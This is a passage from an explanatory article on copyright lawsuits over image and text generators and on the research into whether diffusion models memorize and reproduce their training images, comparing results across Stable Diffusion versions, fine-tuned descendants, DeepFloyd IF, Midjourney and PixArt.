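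In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and noted that no court had considered it for an AI model (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She also had the order state that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. She refused to let Stability AI appeal her finding that some generated watermarks infringed Getty's trade marks. Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe that finding as limited and historic.

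The Court of Appeal hearing was due in November 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK without containing any images. If Getty loses, it will probably still be unclear whether a model that has demonstrably memorized someone's photograph infringes, because the appeal doesn't depend on evidence of memorization.

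### Memorized songs in Munich

On November 11, 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a case with evidence of memorization. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT return much of the lyrics, and the court ruled out coincidence because the matching passages were too long and complex.

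OpenAI argued that its language models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. It also said that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court held that the lyrics were present in the weights in a form that counts as reproduction, even though they were spread over many numbers as probabilities, because a machine could make them readable again. German law allows some copying for the automated analysis of text and data, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover lasting copies inside a model. OpenAI said it intended to appeal, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

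The same court later applied similar reasoning to recorded music in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the ruling, which covered six sample compositions. The court found infringement in the copying for training, the memorization within the model, the offering of the model to the public, and the songs the model produced. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards detail but still counts as a copy.

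An image generator's weights resemble a JPEG file in that neither lists the original pixel values, and a JPEG can still be a copy. But a JPEG holds one picture, which its owner can delete without affecting any other. The weights produce many different pictures, and removing a memorized one usually means changing numbers that the model also uses for something else.

The Suno and Getty rulings describe models very differently, and The Freelance says they directly contradict each other, but much of the difference comes from the cases the parties brought. GEMA presented evidence that the models could reproduce particular works, while Getty conceded that the weights contained none of its photographs. Smith therefore didn't have to decide whether memorizing a work counts as storing it. The Munich court didn't hold that a model contains everything in its training set.

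German judges also have to follow the Court of Justice of the European Union, which is considering its first case on generative AI. McDermott (2026), in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*, reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, issued an opinion on November 3, 2026. The dispute is about chatbots and news content, so the judgment might not deal with memorization.

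### The suits in the United States

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in California in January 2023, allege that Stable Diffusion itself contains compressed copies of their work, a position Getty avoided in London. They also point to a statement by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The file is too small for this to be literally true of every image, though it may be nearly true of some.

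In August 2024, Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss the artists' main copyright claims. He wrote that the works might be in the model as mathematical representations, and that this didn't bar the claim at that stage. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he didn't find that the model contains copies, which the artists still have to prove.

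Getty has also sued Stability AI in the United States, where it says the training took place. A US court can therefore consider the training claim that Getty had to drop in London. Mills & Reeve report that Getty withdrew its original Delaware suit and filed a new one in the Northern District of California. The new case was at the pre-trial stage when they wrote, before the UK appeal.

In a newer case, Evox Productions, a company that photographs cars, accuses Stability AI, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission (Law360, *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*). The three companies asked the court to dismiss the claims on October 12, 2026. They argue that training was fair use, that Evox sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", which copyright doesn't protect (PayAuthors,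 *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

A ruling that training is fair use wouldn't necessarily settle whether the weights infringe. In a 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguished the copying done during training from any copy that remains afterwards, and concluded that the weights themselves can infringe if they retain substantial protected expression from a work. A court might excuse the copying during training because the model learns general patterns from it, but still object to distributing weights that can reproduce a particular photograph.

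### Disagreements about fact and law

The best argument that the weights can contain a copy is that the model can return far more detail of a training image than its inputs supply. Suppose Ines types her caption and gets her photograph back, with the same boats in the same places. The caption has 25 characters. The starting grid is random and was drawn without reference to her picture, and even choosing the best result from 500 grids adds only about nine bits. Almost all the detail must therefore have come from the model. Putting her photograph through the encoder and decoder is different, because she supplies the picture herself.

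The best argument against treating the weights as a copy is that being able to produce a picture isn't the same as being a copy of it. The weights work as a general tool for making new pictures. Researchers have extracted only a tiny share of the training images, mostly by using the captions most likely to reproduce them. If one memorized photograph made the whole file an infringing copy, the photograph's owner might be able to block the distribution of a model that almost never reproduces it.

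Experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides could accept that the model returns the kiosk image with a pixel distance of 0.03 and still disagree about whether the weights should legally count as a copy. Other parts of the dispute depend on evidence, such as training records and extraction tests.

| Question | Fact or law? | Answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company train on the picture? | Fact | Stability AI conceded this for at least some of Getty's pictures |
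| Can the model return a near copy of it? | Fact | Yes for a few hundred known pictures; Getty offered no evidence about its own |
| Do weights that can return a work count as a copy of it? | Law | Yes for songs, according to the Munich court; Getty didn't argue this in London |
| Can a model be an infringing copy in the UK if it never contained one? | Law | No, according to the High Court; Getty appealed |
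| Was copying pictures for training fair use in the US? | Both | The defendants in the Evox case say it was |

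## What results on one model say about related models

Most of the evidence on copying comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Whether it applies to SDXL, PixArt or Stable Diffusion 3 depends on what they share with those models. Two models can share a design, a component such as the autoencoder, the weights they were trained from, or some of their training images, and sharing one of these doesn't imply sharing the others.

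### One extraction test on six generators

Webster searched six image generators for copies of training images. To find promising captions quickly, he relied on the fact that a memorized caption gives a sharp picture after a single denoising step, while an ordinary one gives a blur because the network is still averaging over many possible pictures. He scored the captions of 2 million heavily duplicated LAION images this way on Stable Diffusion 1, using one pass through the U-Net per caption, and then examined the most suspicious ones more closely.

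In the table, an exact copy matches the training image paired with the caption, and a retrieved copy matches a different training image. A template copy matches a training image except in one region, such as the carpet in a furniture advertisement.

| Model | Relation to Stable Diffusion 1 | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | – | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| OpenJourney | same weights, trained further on Midjourney pictures | 73 | 14 | 29 |
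| RealisticVision | same weights, trained further for photographic realism | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | similar U-Net, new weights, overlapping images | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | different design, overlapping images | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | undisclosed | 2 | 5 | 8 |

These counts are biased toward Stable Diffusion 1 because Webster used that model to select the captions. A picture that only DeepFloyd IF had memorized would probably not turn up. Midjourney's count is low partly because Webster tried only about 100 captions on it, typing them by hand, compared with 500 on DeepFloyd IF.

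### Descent from the same weights

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are community models that started from Stable Diffusion 1's weights. Both still reproduce many of its training images, and RealisticVision made more exact copies than the original. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) lists the labels that Webster published for 500 prompts on each model. RealisticVision produced some kind of copy for 354 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 345. These counts are higher than the table's, presumably because several prompts can lead to the same template.

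A developer who fine-tunes a model can therefore distribute copies of pictures that were never in the fine-tuning set. If RealisticVision returned Ines's photograph of the kiosk, its developer might never have seen the photograph. Ines could check where the copy came from by typing the same caption into Stable Diffusion 1.4. If that model also returned the photograph, the copy probably came from the original training rather than the fine-tuning.

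A copy can also come from the fine-tuning itself, so finding one in a fine-tuned model doesn't prove that the base model has it too. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) photographed a coffee mug beside a phone in three positions, pasted different patterns over part of each photograph, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the edited photographs. The model then reproduced the three scenes with new patterns. When they repeated the experiment with more realistic product pictures, the model no longer reproduced whole scenes, but it still reproduced individual objects.

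Versions 1.4 and 1.5 were both trained starting from version 1.2. Huang and colleagues ran their detector of memorized prompts on both, using the same 500 suspected prompts. With the first three denoising steps and one seed, the detector had an AUC of 0.988 on version 1.4 and 0.979 on version 1.5. The prompts stand out from ordinary ones almost as clearly in 1.5, so the two versions probably memorized many of the same pictures. But the detector measures unusual changes in the latent, so its AUC isn't a count of shared copies. For version 2.1, which has separately trained weights, they used a different list of 219 prompts.

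How much of what a model learned survives further training depends on how long that training lasts and what it changes. A short fine-tuning run on a few thousand portraits is unlikely to change much of what the network learned about furniture advertisements. The training that turned PixArt-α into PixArt-Σ changed far more, because it introduced a new autoencoder and 33 million larger pictures. If PixArt-α reproduces a training image, that is a good reason to test PixArt-Σ for the same image, but only weak evidence that PixArt-Σ reproduces it too.

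A model can also inherit weights from one with a different design. Jiang and colleagues built a pixel-space version of Z-Image that has no autoencoder, but most of its weights come from the original latent diffusion model. A search for memorized pictures in the pixel-space version should therefore start with captions that make the original reproduce them.

### Overlapping training images

DeepFloyd IF, a generator from a research group at Stability AI, is a useful comparison because it has little in common with Stable Diffusion 1 except the source of its training images, which came largely from LAION. It works on pixels, without an autoencoder, and uses a T5 text encoder instead of CLIP. It still reproduced 17 of the pictures in Webster's test. Shared components or inherited weights can't explain this, so the shared training images are the likely cause.

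Midjourney hasn't published its training data, but version 4 also reproduced pictures in LAION. This is strong evidence that its training set included copies of them or close variants. Webster suspects that Midjourney removed duplicates before training, because version 4 made so few exact copies, but this is a guess based on only about 100 prompts.

Two models trained on the same image don't necessarily both memorize it. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 both trained on selections from LAION-5B, yet the number of exact copies fell from 71 in version 1 to 4 in version 2. Yarkoni and colleagues also found templates in DeepFloyd IF that they hadn't found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Which images a model memorizes depends on the filters, captions, number of repeats and length of training.

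### What deduplication changes

Esser and colleagues ran a more direct test of deduplication while preparing the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. They compared two models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one trained on images with only exact duplicates removed and the other on images with near-duplicates (pairs with an SSCD similarity above 0.5) removed as well.

Comparing every pair of images in a huge dataset would take too long, so the researchers first sorted the images into 16,000 clusters of similar pictures and searched for near-duplicates within each cluster. They then ran Nasr and colleagues' search for repeated outputs on both models, again generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images. To avoid false matches between pictures with similar gray backgrounds, they divided every picture into 16 tiles of 128 by 128 pixels, compared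 tiles in the same position, and used the largest difference as the distance between two pictures. They flagged any group of at least 10 pictures in which every pair was less than 0.15 apart by this measure.

Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of flagged images by a factor of five. The number also fell when they required larger or smaller groups.

Researchers disagree about why Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes so few exact copies. Kim and No attribute this to its new padding, but padding can't explain the difference in copying between Esser and colleagues' two models, which have the same architecture. Deduplication clearly matters even with the newer padding, though the old padding could have made copying worse in version 1.4.

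Esser and colleagues call the flagged images "potentially memorized" because the test detects repeated outputs but doesn't match them to training images. The captions came from the most duplicated images, so the results are little evidence about images that appeared only once. The experiment tested a method that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 3, but not Stable Diffusion 3 itself, which has a different network trained for longer on other images. The fivefold reduction may not carry over to that model.

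### Shared autoencoders and text encoders

A decoder leaves slight traces in the pictures it produces. If you run one of these pictures through the matching encoder and decoder again, it usually changes less than a camera photograph would, because it already lacks the details the decoder can't represent. AEROBLADE, a method for detecting generated images, relies on this difference. An investigator can also estimate which of several autoencoders produced a picture by checking which one changes it least.

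The result identifies the autoencoder, but not the model or its training images. Stable Diffusion 1.4, its fine-tuned descendants and PixArt-α can all use the same decoder, so a picture with its traces could come from any of them. The picture might not even be generated. If Ines ran her own photograph through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, the output would carry the same traces, even though no denoising network was involved.

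A shared text encoder has more influence on copying, because it determines how a caption reaches the denoising network. The padding problem may not carry over from Stable Diffusion 1 to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses the same CLIP encoder but combines it with two others and takes its token vectors from the second-to-last layer. Kim and No tested neither Stable Diffusion 3 nor FLUX, and wrote that nobody had yet examined those models systematically for memorization. If the problem did carry over, it would affect how easily a caption retrieves a memorized picture, but the denoising network would still need to have learned that picture in training.

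### The same design

Models with the same design may reproduce pictures in the same way, even if the pictures are different. Kim and colleagues worked out how this happens in latent diffusion models with guidance. At the first step, the input is pure noise. Without the prompt, the network's best estimate of the clean latent is close to μ, the average of all the training latents. With a memorized caption, the estimate is already close to one training latent, z*. At guidance scale w, the combined estimate is then about

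ẑ₀ = μ + w · (z* − μ)

Suppose one number is 0.1 in the average latent and 0.5 in the memorized one. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the combined estimate is 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.1, far beyond the memorized value. This pushes the next noisy latent strongly toward the memorized picture. The network processes that latent both with and without the prompt, so the estimate without the prompt starts to move toward the picture too. If both estimates reach 0.5 by the last step, the difference between them is zero and the result is 0.5.

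The experiments testing this account used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and RealisticVision, with 20 pictures generated for each caption. On version 1.4, 135 of 446 captions produced at least one picture with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the caption's training image. For these captions, the model's estimate with the prompt was already unusually close to the training latent at the first step. The other two models behaved similarly. Version 2.1 has separately trained weights and a different text encoder, so the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on version 1.4's particular weights or text encoder.

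The mathematics assumes that the network has a very low training loss on a particular image and caption, but doesn't predict which images will meet that condition. Two companies could train identical networks on separate collections, and both networks could copy pictures in this way without memorizing any of the same ones.

PixArt-α and SDXL also predict noise and use guidance, so the account probably applies to them. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use rectified flow. Kim and colleagues haven't extended their analysis to such models, but they think a similar mechanism may operate in them.

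### Direct tests on newer models

Yarkoni and colleagues tested some newer generators after starting with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For that first model, they used 108 short product phrases, such as "unisex T-shirt", mostly taken from the categories of shopping sites. They combined each phrase with a description such as "floral" or "abstract art" and generated 11,400 pictures in total. Of the 108 phrases, 43 led to at least one recognizable template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in all. Some showed real people who had modeled the products, though the prompts named nobody.

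The researchers then tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell (a fast version of FLUX.1) and Midjourney v6.1 with phrases that had worked on older models. All three produced some template copies, but fewer than the older models did. In Midjourney v6.1, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still produced a picture that closely resembled its source. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the whole of one product photograph of a beach towel, but it did generate a person in the same pose. The researchers recognized the pose only because they already knew the template from version 1.4.

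This is good evidence that copying didn't end with Stable Diffusion 2. It can't show how common copying is in the newer models, because the researchers published examples for them but no counts. They also reused prompts that had worked on version 1.4, so they may have missed pictures that the newer models memorized but reproduce only from different prompts.

SDXL and PixArt weren't part of this test, Webster's or Kim and colleagues'. For those models, the evidence from all three studies is indirect.

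### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to PixArt-α

Suppose Ines types "Kiosk at Varnes, low tide" into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gets her photograph back. She wants to know whether PixArt-α has memorized it too.

The two models have broadly the same design. Both remove noise from latents, predict the noise and use guidance, so PixArt-α could reproduce a memorized photograph in much the same way. But this applies to any picture it might have memorized, so it gives her no particular reason to expect the model to reproduce hers.

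They also share an autoencoder, so Ines can encode her photograph once and use the same latent to measure both networks' losses. But the shared autoencoder is not evidence that PixArt-α trained on the photograph. PixArt-α uses T5 as its text encoder, so findings about CLIP's padding don't apply to it.

Neither model descends from the other, so PixArt-α can't have inherited the photograph from Stable Diffusion. This is the main difference from RealisticVision, where the same finding would make inheritance likely.

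PixArt-α's developers avoided LAION, but if four hundred travel sites reposted her photograph, it was more likely to end up in their internal collection. It could also have entered the training set through JourneyDB's Midjourney pictures, which is more plausible because Webster found that Midjourney v4 reproduced some of the same pictures as Stable Diffusion 1. If the photograph was in the training set, PixArt-α probably processed it far more often than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

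The finding on Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore raises the probability for PixArt-α only slightly, mostly because it suggests that the photograph was widely reposted. Ines would learn more by testing PixArt-α directly. She could try her caption with many seeds, and then a long description of a blue-tiled building beside the water, since PixArt-α learned mainly from machine-written captions.
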